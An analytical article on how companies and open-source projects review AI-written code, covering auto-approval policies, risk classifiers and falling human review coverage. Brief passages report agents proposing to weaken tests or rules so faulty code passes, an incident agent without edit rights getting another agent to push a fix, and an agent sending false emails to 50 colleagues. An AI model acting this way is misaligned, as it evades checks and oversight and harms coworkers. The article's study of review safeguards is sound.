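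CodeRabbit, which sells a separate AI reviewer, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies worry about self-review. In the survey question, "relied on" could mean that the agent's review is the only one, or that it comes before a human review. The second is probably more common, since 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. The 47% figure also doesn't show whether the agent reviews its code in the same session, which is where Khullar and colleagues found the bias.

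Self-review is also common in public GitHub data. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests from coding agents between January 2024 and April 2026 and found an AI review on 8.8% of them, or about 249,000. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 84% of these reviewed pull requests, and a different product reviewed it in 18%. Some received both kinds of review.

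These figures are about products, and a product can run more than one model. Yang and colleagues, for example, ran both Claude and GPT models through GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. A Copilot review of Copilot's code might therefore involve two models, while two competing products might both use Claude. To judge how independent its reviews are, a company should record which model wrote each change, which model reviewed it, and whether the review ran in a new session.

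### Adding a person

A human reviewer is also useful because people and AI reviewers tend to catch different kinds of problems. In the CRBugBench data, people were better than AI reviewers at catching code that would be hard to maintain and worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82% of the known bugs. People caught half of the bugs by design, because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs found before and after the merge, and the model caught 64% of the rest. No one in the study reviewed code with an AI, so the calculation assumes that the human reviewers would have found the same bugs with the AI's comments in front of them.

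Yang and colleagues describe an earlier controlled experiment in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-generated reviews. The AI comments drew the developers' attention to particular parts of the code, and they found a larger number of minor problems. They didn't find more serious problems, save time or feel more confident. The experiment is older than the models in CRBugBench, so better AI comments might help more.

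Evidence from everyday work is mixed too. According to Yang and colleagues, Cihan and colleagues studied 4,335 pull requests in industry and found that developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant. Pull requests also took longer to close on average, which could mean that developers were fixing more problems or disputing the comments.

The opposite worry is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's answer without enough checking. If an AI reviewer finds nothing wrong with the login fix, a tired developer may approve it after a quick look. In the LeadDev survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies the problems an AI reviewer reports. This protects against false alarms but not against missed faults, which produce no comment to verify. In the same survey, 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated code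 but not every detail. That may not be enough to catch a fault in the login fix, because its intent is reasonable.

People's caution about AI-written code doesn't necessarily carry over to their decisions. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, 65% of whom said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. The paper also describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed edit. Labelling the edit as AI-written made no clear difference, though developers accepted more incorrect edits when the code was complex. Neither study tested the effect of an AI reviewer's comments, but the experiment suggests that a label alone won't keep people alert.

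An AI reviewer could do more harm than good if people read less carefully because the AI has already looked. Suppose a person alone catches 50% of faults and the AI catches a third of whatever she misses. Together they catch 67%. If her own catch rate falls to 25%, together they catch 50%, the same as she did alone. The AI might then catch more than a third of what she misses, since some of those faults would be easy ones.

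Nobody knows how far human reviewers' attention falls in practice. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* lists automation bias and fatigue among the questions that still need controlled studies. A company could run such a study by hiding the AI's comments from a random half of its human reviewers until they had submitted their own, then comparing how many planted faults each group found.

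## Deciding which changes a human must review

When reviewers can't keep up, a company can ask them to work faster or send them fewer changes. Meta required a review of every change, "without exception" (Meta, 2022). By 2026, it was merging some changes that no person had reviewed. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer had risen by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

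Meta and several other companies now use auto-approval, in which an automated system lets a change merge without human approval. They reserve human review for changes in higher risk tiers, so the way they assign tiers largely determines which changes people review.

### From a new change to a decision

Companies arrange the decision differently, but a fairly complete version has five steps:

1. Classify the code that the change touches. Some files, such as those for logins and payments, always need a person.
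2. Classify the change itself by its purpose, its size and how hard it would be to undo.
3. Add any required reviewers, such as the code owner of a file.
4. Send the change to a person if an AI reviewer finds a problem, if reviewers disagree, or if the author has tried several times to fix the change and failed.
5. Otherwise, approve the change automatically and log the reasons.

The online shop's login fix would go to a human reviewer at step 1 if the file it changes were on the list of login code. If that file held general customer records instead, the classifier at step 2 would have to detect that a line about a counter affects login security.

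Most companies use a language model for at least part of this decision. In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the web-hosting company Vercel describes using a model to label each change in its largest codebase as high or low risk. Regardless of the model's label, a change to 100 or more files is always high-risk, and a change to a code owner's files always needs human review. A person also reviews the change if the model fails or returns nonsense.

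The required reviewers at step 3 can be AI. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes separate AI reviewers for database migrations, infrastructure and outside packages, each of which skips changes that don't involve its area.

Step 4 is easy to neglect. At the clothing-rental company airCloset, AI reviewers and AI authors go through an average of 10.8 rounds on each change to an internal platform called cortex, and one change took 56, according to Tsuji's *Human-on-the-Loop*. A faulty change may eventually get through if the AI author keeps trying, so such a change would go to a person after a set limit of, say, ten rounds. As a related safeguard, Meta's RADAR system won't auto-approve a developer's change that someone has already rejected.

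The person who submits a change shouldn't choose its risk level. At Ona, which sells a platform for coding agents, engineers can't label their own changes as low-risk because they would have a reason to game the system (Stark, 2026, *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*). Ona also requires a senior manager to approve any edit to the criteria or the AI reviewer's instructions, and treats a switch to another model as a change of policy.

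### Signals and the errors they allow

| Signal | Why a person should look | What the signal can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Login or permission code | One mistake can expose every account | Code elsewhere that the login check depends on |
| Payment code | Money may leave before anyone notices | A rounding rule in a shared file |
| A new database structure | The company may lose data | Code that writes wrong values into the old structure |
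| Size | People and models miss more in large changes | A single faulty line |
| Difficulty of undoing the change | Mistakes last longer | Code that is easy to restore but has permanent effects |
| A weaker test or rule | Later changes face a lower standard | A new test that checks the wrong thing |

Size is the easiest signal to measure, but companies set very different limits. Ona's AI reviewer can approve a change of up to 999 lines, far more than most people can read carefully in one sitting. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, says in *AI is approving our pull requests* that it refuses to auto-approve large changes and tells authors to break them up. Smaller changes are easier to review and undo, but a developer or agent could divide one risky change into several that each look safe.

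Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, argues that a 500-line change across 15 files is equally complex with or without tests. His company, Customer.io, therefore measures complexity first, raises the level if the change touches a sensitive area, and only then considers tests and other evidence of safety. This order is sensible when an agent can write any number of tests in minutes.

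A change that weakens a test or a rule needs human review, even if it is tiny. Tsuji found that when code broke a rule, an agent would sometimes propose loosening the rule, for example by lowering the amount of testing required or narrowing an automatic check so that it no longer covered the faulty code. The agent justified this by pointing out that existing code already broke the rule. At cortex, changes that weaken a test or a rule are the only kind that an AI reviewer may not approve.

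The hardest changes to classify look harmless but affect critical code elsewhere. When Intercom tested its AI reviewer on old changes, the reviewer flagged a one-line text edit. The team assumed this was a false alarm, but the new wording contradicted a validation check in another part of the codebase.

Bates gives a more serious example. A developer writes a job that finds inactive users and sends their details to an outside service. The job needs only an ID, an activity count and a date, but the object it sends also contains each user's full record, including name and email address. The service stores everything it receives. Email addresses don't appear in the new lines, and the tests pass. An AI reviewer found the problem by tracing what the object contained and where it went.

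Vercel's classifier would probably miss a case like this. It reads the edits, the title and the description, and it can't open other files. That restriction limits the damage if someone manipulates the model, but it also prevents the model from seeing the code that makes an innocent-looking edit dangerous. When the model finds no evidence of risk in the edits, it assigns the low tier. A company could keep the restriction and add a separate AI reviewer that has access to the whole codebase and can raise the tier but not lower it.

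Meta also scores each change with a machine-learning model that predicts whether the change will cause an incident. The company first used the score to decide which changes could merge during a code freeze, when developers normally can't merge anything, and later used it to skip reviews. Meta (2025) says that more than 10,000 changes merged during one freeze in 2024, with minimal impact on live services.

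RADAR's limits depend on who or what wrote the change. By default, a developer's own change has to be among the safest 5%. Some automated tools that make one narrow kind of edit, such as deleting unused code, only have to be in the safest 50%, provided they have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely rejected or reverted their work. The looser limit makes sense for these tools because they will probably keep making the same kind of edit, while a developer's next change may be completely different.

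### Ten changes in the wrong tier

Suppose another company merges 200 high-risk and 800 low-risk changes in a month. Its classifier labels 5% of the high-risk changes as low-risk and labels all the others correctly. People review every change labeled high-risk and no others.

| | Labelled high-risk | Labelled low-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk changes | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Low-risk changes | 0 | 800 | 800 |
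| Human reviews | 190 | 0 | 190 |

Ten of the 200 high-risk changes are left out of the high-risk tier and merge without human review. The company can still report 100% human coverage of the tier, because people reviewed all 190 changes in it, even though they reviewed only 95% of the changes that were actually high-risk.

The reported coverage of the high-risk tier wouldn't fall if the classifier got worse. If it mislabelled 100 of the 200 high-risk changes as lower risk, people would review only the other 100, and the reported coverage would still be 100%.

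A more cautious classifier might miss only 1% of the high-risk changes but send 10% of the low-risk ones to people. Two risky changes instead of ten would merge without human review, and people would do 278 reviews instead of 190. That's 11 extra reviews for each additional risky change caught, which seems worthwhile for login code but excessive for page colours.

Vercel tuned its classifier in this direction. It labels 92% of security changes and 93% of changes that affect data integrity as high-risk, so about one in 13 of these changes ends up in the low tier. The rule on code owners' files presumably catches some of those.

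To find the ten mislabelled changes, people have to review some of the low-risk tier. A random tenth of that tier would contain one of them on average. Clinton says people at Anthropic review a risk-weighted sample of automated approvals, which should find more mistakes for the same effort if the weights are accurate. But a change that the system wrongly rates as completely safe will also have a low weight, so some of the sample should be random.

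### Policies in use

The companies below have published figures for auto-approval. All the outcomes are self-reported.

| Company or system | Changes merged without human review | Where a person must approve | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 58% | High-risk changes, code owners' files, 100 or more files | None of 671 reverted |
| Customer.io | Over 60% | Changes to architecture or infrastructure, and any that break other software | No incidents from 500 |
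| Intercom | 19% | Large or complex changes | No reverts in a pilot of just over 100 |
| cortex | About 100% of 769 in 30 days | Changes that relax a rule or standard | Half merged within 31 minutes |
| Ona | Not stated | 1,000 lines or more, and changes to logins, databases, infrastructure or monitoring | Median wait for approval fell from 169 minutes to 4 |
| Meta's RADAR | Not stated as a share | Open-source code, code under financial-reporting law, anything that fails a check | Reverted a third as often as other changes |

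At Ona, a person always clicks the merge button after the AI approves a change. Auditors can therefore see who merged it, but the click isn't a second human review, since that person may be the engineer who wrote the change.

An outside analyst could misread the record at cortex in a different way. The AI reviewer runs on the assigned colleague's computer and posts its approvals from there. If it uses that colleague's GitHub account, the record would appear to show full human coverage even in a month with almost no human review.

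Anthropic decides file by file which changes a human must review. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu says that a code owner still reviews every change to the core of the company's coding product, while the AI reviewer alone handles many changes to its outer layers. The team started with human review of everything and, over more than six months, removed it for particular files once the AI reviewer was catching "100% of the issues there". Clinton says some whole codebases at Anthropic still require human approval.

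The 100% covers only issues that somebody noticed. While people were reviewing those files, they could point out problems the AI had missed. Once they stop, the company learns of such problems only from an incident or a later check. After an incident, Wu's team adds the responsible change to the tests for its AI reviewer.

Google's official position is stricter. Engineers still approve all of the code, according to Keegan's *75%*. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes one Google Cloud team that lets a reviewer approve a change on condition that it later passes its tests. This avoids 12-hour waits for a colleague in another time zone.

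OpenAI has published no comparable company-wide rule. In the product Lopopolo describes, human review is optional and few checks can block a merge, though he says this approach would be irresponsible for a team that produced less code. By contrast, GitLab's *Automated MR Security Reviewer* requires a person to confirm the AI's security findings before anyone merges or blocks a change because of them.

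### How much the results prove

RADAR's results look the most impressive. By the time of the paper, it had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes.

But Meta chose those changes because they were unlikely to cause incidents. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at about 13 times the rate of the rest, whoever reviewed them. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of skipping human review from the effect of picking safe changes, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random. In a footnote, they seem to say that experts examined the incidents and concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. That would be better evidence,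 but the wording is ambiguous.

The paper also claims that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible, since a 100% cut would bring the time to zero. DX's *What are code reviews even for* interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, or a cut of about 70%.

Vercel made a fairer comparison between low-risk changes with and without human review. None of the 671 unreviewed changes had to be reverted, compared with two of the 513 reviewed ones. At the reviewed group's rate, the unreviewed group would have had two or three reverts, so zero could easily be luck. Engineers also decided when to ask for a review, and they may have asked when they were less sure of the code.

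Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code and 5.39% of human-written ones, but these rates compare changes by who wrote them, not by who reviewed them. If 0.53% is the normal rate for AI-written code, it is unsurprising that a pilot of about 100 changes had no reverts.

None of these measures would count the login fix as a failure until an attacker used it.

### Should a person approve every change?

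One argument for universal approval is accountability. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* describes the pull request as a social contract under which nothing ships until a person is willing to take responsibility for it. Supporters of selective review reply that somebody can take responsibility for a change without a colleague's approval. At Intercom, the engineer who ships a change has to watch it go live and be ready to undo it. This works well for honest mistakes, but not against a dishonest employee or someone who has stolen an employee's password. GitHub's position has also softened, since it is now testing approvals by Copilot.

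Reviewers also learn how a program works by reading each other's changes. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that teams used to gain this shared knowledge as a side effect of review. Adams and colleagues think that Meta currently loses little of it, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people normally review, but that this may change as automation expands. A team probably learns little from approving repeated spelling corrections. It could lose much more if auto-approval spread to ordinary features, and nobody would notice until something broke.

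The argument I find hardest to dismiss is about unfamiliar faults. 

A list of risky areas covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. Clinton describes an AI agent at Anthropic that could investigate incidents but had no permission to edit code. After a model upgrade, it messaged another agent that could edit code and asked it to push a fix. Nobody had told the first agent to do this, and the company caught it because a person had to review the fix.

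Companies that use selective review reply that people miss unfamiliar faults too. Intercom notes that human reviewers had approved all the product changes behind its past outages. Vercel had one rollback linked to an incident during its trial, and a person had approved that change after the classifier labelled it high-risk. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because when every change needs human approval, a person will have approved every change that causes a fault for customers, however many other faults reviewers stopped.

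The main argument for selective review is that reviewers have limited attention and hurried approvals add little. Before Vercel changed its policy, people approved over half of the changes in its biggest codebase without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Boonstra describes "approval fatigue" among developers who must constantly confirm small steps by AI agents and start clicking "Approve" by reflex. If these developers had to approve every change, they could end up reading very little of what they approve.

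A defender of universal approval can answer that some approvals without comments follow a careful reading. Adams and colleagues also point out that authors may take more care when they know a colleague will look, a benefit that doesn't show up in the comments.

Selective review is worthwhile only if people spend the saved time on riskier changes. Vercel offers some evidence that they do. The average reviewer's workload fell from 13 changes a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes waited 9 hours for a first review instead of 24.7. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27% of high-risk changes, up from 6%, although the new warning labels may have prompted some of these comments. But people still approved 11.9% of high-risk changes with barely a look, compared with 12.4% before.

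On this evidence, exempting a narrow tier of low-risk changes from human review is easier to defend than reviewing every change or none. Few people would want to read every spelling correction, and no published result shows that it is safe to stop reading changes to login code.

### Reviewing after the merge

A company can also postpone human review instead of dropping it. Under RADAR, a developer whose change passes the standard checks can merge it immediately, and a colleague reviews it later. If the change also passes stricter checks, nobody has to review it.

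Post-merge review removes the wait, but the code may already be live when the reviewer opens it. At Intercom, a merged change reaches customers in 12 minutes on average. Developers can nearly always restore the old code, because the codebase keeps earlier versions, but they can't always reverse what the new code did while it was live.

| Faulty change | What a later reviewer can undo | What may be permanent |
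|---|---|---|
| Wrong text on a web page | The text | Very little |
| The login fix | The misplaced line | Break-ins that have already happened |
| The job that sends out full user records | Future transfers | Copies of personal data outside the company |
| A migration that deletes a column of data | The database structure | Any data without a backup |

Sent emails are another effect that reverting the code can't undo. When Boonstra used an AI agent to add a button, the agent also clicked it, which sent false messages to 50 of her colleagues.

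Lopopolo prefers to correct mistakes after the merge because he thinks corrections take little effort. But his team's engineers used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up poor AI-written code, until they automated most of that work. Undoing a change also gets harder once other changes depend on it.

Teams can compromise between reviewing before and after the merge. RADAR waits for a set period before it merges an approved change from an automated tool, so that a person can still reject the change. A team can also merge a feature that is switched off, which Vercel treats as low-risk. The risk then comes when somebody switches the feature on, and a company that does this through a settings page may not review that step.

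Review after merging works best for changes whose effects are as easy to reverse as their code. If the login fix merges on a Friday afternoon and a colleague finds a problem with it on Monday, he can restore the old behaviour in minutes, but attackers will have had the weekend to guess passwords.

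## How coverage has changed as AI writes more code

Companies began to exempt changes from human review because the number of changes was growing faster than the number of people who could read them. The workload is easy to calculate:

reviews per person = changes × reviewers per change ÷ available reviewers

Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a week, each change has one human reviewer, and 100 people share the work. Each person does 10 reviews a week. If AI tools triple the number of changes and the company adds no reviewers, each person has to do 30 to cover them all. If everyone still does 10, the share of changes reviewed by a human falls from 100% to 33%.

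The formula counts reviews regardless of how long they take. If the number of changes rises from ten to 30, a reviewer who cuts the time spent on each from half an hour to ten minutes can still review them all in five hours, and coverage stays at 100%. A growing workload can therefore reduce the number of changes people review, the care they take, or both.

### A company that doubled its output

He et al. followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged per month within a year. That number nearly doubled in ten months. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests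 as AI-written, up from almost none.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing code grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. Output per developer also doubled, which implies that the number of developers writing code grew to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers therefore kept pace with the number of authors, and the load on each reviewer rose because each author was producing twice as much.

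Human coverage fell from 89% to 68%. If 100 people had split the reviewing of 1,000 changes a week before the growth, and 150 people had split 3,100 afterwards, with one reviewer for each reviewed change, the average load would still have risen from about 9 reviews per person a week to about 14.

| Situation | Human coverage | Reviews per person per week |
|---|---|---|
| Before the growth | 89% | 8.9 |
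| After, if coverage had stayed the same | 89% | 18.4 |
| After, if each person's workload had stayed the same | 43% | 8.9 |
| After, at the coverage the company had | 68% | 14.1 |

On these assumptions, each person did 58% more reviews, but coverage still fell by 21 points. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so if the reviewed changes grew as much as the rest, each reviewer had nearly three times as many lines to read.

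Judging by their comments, reviewers didn't read all of those lines as carefully as before. The share of pull requests with a substantive review, meaning at least one written human comment, fell from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without comment stayed near 50%, so nearly all of the fall in human coverage was in substantive reviews, which leave evidence that someone read the code.

Percentages hide how much the totals grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had 310 by April 2026, which divide up roughly like this:

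| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number per reviewer hardly changed. In the researchers' data, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled. Three a month may have been all that reviewers had time for, or it may have been a habit. The rest of the additional changes were approved silently or had no human review, and the number without human review grew ninefold.

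AI reviewers took over much of the code review. Their coverage rose from about 19% to 84% and passed human coverage soon after the company announced its target.

The queue for human review built up during 2025. At the worst point, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge or closure. That figure fell in early 2026 because more changes skipped the queue, some of them through the auto-approval that the company introduced late in the period. Among pull requests with a substantive review, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the growth.

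In IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy*, Darren Meyer, a researcher at the security company Checkmarx, blames the decline in human review on pressure from managers, investors and the market to ship faster. That is plausible here, because the company's target counted merged pull requests, and carefully reviewing a colleague's code adds nothing to the reviewer's own count.

This is one company, and an unusual one. It didn't limit spending on AI tools, and much of its code was in new repositories, where AI raised output most. A company with older code and a smaller AI budget would probably have had less extra code to review.

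### Why human-written changes lost reviewers too

He and colleagues tested whether the fall happened because people skip AI-written changes. They compared pull requests with and without the AI label from the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, labelled pull requests were 0.2 percentage points less likely to get a human review, which is indistinguishable from no difference.

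AI-written and human-written changes have to be compared within the same month because AI use rose while coverage fell. Suppose people review 90% of all changes one January, when AI writes 10% of them, and 70% the next January, when AI writes 90%. If the company merges 1,000 changes each January, people review 720 of the 1,000 AI-written changes and 880 of the 1,000 human-written ones across the two months. The combined totals show a 16-point gap, even though people reviewed both kinds at the same rate in each month. Differences between developers can also create a misleading gap, if colleagues seldom check the work of those who use AI most.

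AI could still have caused most of the fall by raising the number of changes. A reviewer with 20 changes waiting has less time for each one, including those written by people. If so, a company that wants to protect its human-written code has to shorten the queue or decide which changes matter most, because telling reviewers to be suspicious of AI doesn't give them more time.

Reviewers don't seem to have approved AI-written changes with little scrutiny, either. In the same comparison, AI-labelled pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merge or closure, though they didn't need more rounds of revision. This is compatible with the overall decline in comments because the comparison is between changes from the same month, and both kinds received fewer comments over time.

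The finding is limited because, by April 2026, so few pull requests lacked the label that there was little to compare with. AI-written changes may also differ from the others in ways other than size.

### Coverage in public AI projects

Public repositories show a different pattern. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before their methods could detect any coding agents, with the nine months to June 2026. They separated out 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The totals in the last row below are sums of the study's monthly counts.

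| Merged pull requests | Human coverage, January–March 2024 | Human coverage, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77% | 79% |
| Detected AI use | None detected | 71% |
| Very high-volume accounts | 49% | 20% |
| All | 76% | 68% |

The 68% matches the company's figure only by coincidence. Coverage fell for everyone at the company, whereas here it would have been 77% in both periods without the 42 high-volume accounts. Those accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from under 5% in early 2024 to 15% in the second quarter of 2026, and people reviewed a shrinking share of their pull requests.

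Bodkin and colleagues defined these accounts by volume alone and didn't check what the accounts submitted, so AI agents may not be the cause. Some accounts may belong to employees who run scripts that make the same small edit everywhere. Others may copy in code from a private codebase, where colleagues could have reviewed it already.

Newer projects also account for much of the drop. Among the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter of the study, people reviewed 44% of the high-volume accounts' pull requests in June 2026, down slightly from early 2024. Overall coverage in those repositories rose from 76% to about 78%. Established AI projects have kept reviewing at about the same rate while taking in a lot of detectably AI-written code.

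The median gap of 8.1 percentage points in review rates between pull requests with and without detected AI use disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors. In June 2026, the weighted average was 78% for both kinds, so the typical contributor works in a project that reviews AI-written changes as often as others.

Comments have declined everywhere. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about 4 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 they wrote 1.8 on changes without detected AI use and 1.4 on changes with it. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced attention, and it may be one, but longer changes explain more of the decline than fewer comments do:

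| Human-reviewed changes, excluding high-volume accounts | Average lines | Comments per change |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 366 | 1.45 |
| June 2026, no detected AI use | 603 | 1.10 |
| June 2026, detected AI use | 772 | 1.11 |

Comments per change fell by about a quarter, and reviewers wrote as many per AI-written change as per other change. The average change also grew by two-thirds or more. Unless most of the added lines are in generated files, there is now far more code to review for each comment.

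Open-source projects can also protect their reviewers by closing strangers' pull requests after a glance, whereas an engineering manager can't usually reject half of what her own staff produce. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Afroz and colleagues studied 294 repositories and found that one-time contributors' merge rate was 18% lower than they would have expected without AI-generated contributions. Rejecting more proposals keeps coverage of merged changes high, but maintainers still have to spend time on the rejections, and some of the people they turn away would have become regular contributors.

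### Pull requests from coding agents

Two studies of AIDev, a dataset of AI agents' pull requests from 2025, report much lower review coverage. In one, Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests in popular repositories. They found no recorded review for 61%, reviews only by AI for 23%, and some human participation for 16%.

Agents' pull requests are concentrated in repositories where people leave little record of reviewing code. In the repositories where a comparison was possible, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones, with unreviewed pull requests included in both totals. In the remaining repositories, people took part in reviewing only about 10% of agents' pull requests. The repository made a much bigger difference to human review than whether an agent or a person had written the code.

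People's role in those reviews differed more. People alone reviewed 25% of the human-written pull requests that had a review, compared with 8% of the agent-written ones. Many of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool.

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, added human-written pull requests from the same repositories and period to AIDev. They then counted how many merged without a comment or review from anyone except bots and the account that opened the pull request.

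| Who opened the merged pull request | Number | No comment or review from another person |
|---|---|---|
| A person, without a detected agent | 140,042 | 20% |
| A person, with an agent | 19,263 | 79% |
| An agent's own account | 4,751 | 2% |

Agents wrote code in both of the cases in the bottom two rows, but people responded to 98% of the pull requests in one and 21% in the other. That difference is hard to explain by reviewers' carelessness about AI-written code alone.

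The most likely explanation is that feedback is counted by account. A developer's comments on her agent's work, even just "fix the tests", count as another person's feedback if the agent used its own account, but not if it used hers. So neither the 98% nor the 21% measures how often a second person checked the agent's work, though the 21% is closer.

Gao and colleagues also grouped people by whether they had written any of the project's code before its first AI-assisted pull request. Among those who hadn't, 87% of the merged AI-assisted pull requests had no response from anyone else, compared with 61% among the main contributors. AI-assisted pull requests from people with no earlier code in the project merged after an average of just over four hours, while human-written ones from the same group took almost four days.

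A stranger normally can't merge code into a popular project, so somebody with permission must have merged the AI-assisted changes that went in after four hours. That person may have been a maintainer who looked at the change without commenting, or the author herself, since this analysis would count someone who had just joined the project's team or changed her username as an outsider. The four-hour merges therefore don't necessarily show that strangers can get unread AI code into these projects. Gao and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted changes may be easier tasks, but they didn't examine the tasks, and easier tasks wouldn't explain why newcomers got less feedback than the main contributors.

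### Why the figures disagree

Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' pull requests merging without review in their sample of public repositories fell from over 50% early in the study to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate of about 14% for human-written ones. In May 2025, a third of the repositories with agents' pull requests had merged all of them unreviewed, compared with 13% in February 2026. The AIDev figures may describe a period when developers were trying out agents on their own projects, before teams had made agents part of their usual process.

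The table puts the main results side by side.

| Source | Changes | What counts as a review | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | One company, April 2026 | Any human review, including silent approval | 68% for both kinds together | 68% for both kinds together |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged, AI projects, June 2026 | Formal review by a person other than the author | 71% | 79% |
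| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, public repositories, February 2026 | Any recorded review | About 88% | About 86% |
| Gao and colleagues | Merged, popular repositories, 2025 | Comment or review from another person | 21% from people's accounts, 98% from agents' | 80% |
| Duma and colleagues | Merged or not, repositories with both kinds, 2025 | Written comment from a person | 30% | 31% |

The widest disagreement about human-written code comes from how studies count approvals without comments. Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, and the other sources generally don't. In the projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, people formally reviewed more than three-quarters of the changes that didn't come from the high-volume accounts, but only 20% to 26% of those changes had a human comment on a specific line. Counting only the changes with such comments would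 have given about the same coverage as Duma and colleagues reported.

Who counts as a second person matters more when AI writes the code. The improvement that Agarwal and colleagues found is encouraging, but a recorded review isn't always independent. In their data, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40% of agents' pull requests, so coverage by someone who wasn't involved in the prompt was well below 88%.

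The mix of projects also affects review rates, since many public repositories belong to one person, who has nobody to ask for a review. CodePulse's *Analysis of 802,979 GitHub pull requests reveals self-merge rates hit 71%* (2026) reports that authors merged 71% of public pull requests themselves in 2025, up from 68% in 2024. Some of these changes may still have been reviewed, because an author can merge her own change after colleagues have approved it. CodePulse, which published the figures in a press release, nevertheless concludes that nearly three-quarters of code ships without another developer's approval of the merge. CodePulse also reports that 90% of changes over 1,000 lines had no formal review, up from 83%. That figure is more relevant, though it too covers both hobby projects and serious ones.

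A high merge rate isn't evidence of review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, a website that tracks agents on GitHub, puts Claude Code's merge rate at 91.5% and Devin's at 61.3%. According to the site, a high merge rate combined with a low review rate means that the agent merged its own work, not that a person approved it.

Averages over all agents can also make the differences look small. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests generally merged faster and received more comments than human-written ones, but the overall differences were negligible. The comment finding doesn't fit well with the near-silence that Gao and colleagues found. However, comment totals can include bots' comments and the developer's own instructions, so they may be a poor measure of how many other people read the code.

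For a company deciding what to expect, I would give the most weight to the results from He and colleagues. Their data come from one workplace with real reviewers, cover more than two years, and include silent approvals as a separate category. The public data are better evidence about open-source projects, where coverage depends heavily on which repositories and accounts are sampled.

### What happened to the code afterwards

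At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and it didn't rise among developers who took up AI. If reviewers had been stopping many faults, lower review coverage should have let more of them through and led to more reverts.

The researchers also checked whether authors had to repair their own work. In the week after an AI-labelled change merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests these developers were busier in general and not just fixing mistakes.

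He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality. That seems right, but a slower decline may not show up in reverts.

Reverts depend on somebody noticing a fault. If fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer faults, so lower coverage could even reduce the number of reverts.

Developers also often write a new fix instead of undoing the faulty change. He and colleagues estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes could be repairing new faults in AI-written code or clearing a backlog of old ones, and the researchers had no data to tell which. AI tools also write more uniform pull request titles, which makes fixes easier to recognise and may inflate the count.

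The follow-up check counts only fixes the original author made within two weeks, so it leaves out later fixes and fixes by colleagues. The researchers had no incident records, and neither reverts nor quick fixes measure how hard the code will be to maintain.

Studies of public code examine quality more closely, but they don't measure the effect of review itself. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran a rule-based scanner on code before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Most of the new problems were "code smells", patterns that make code harder to maintain. Outright bugs were less common but often severe. The researchers concluded that a merge isn't a reliable sign of good code.

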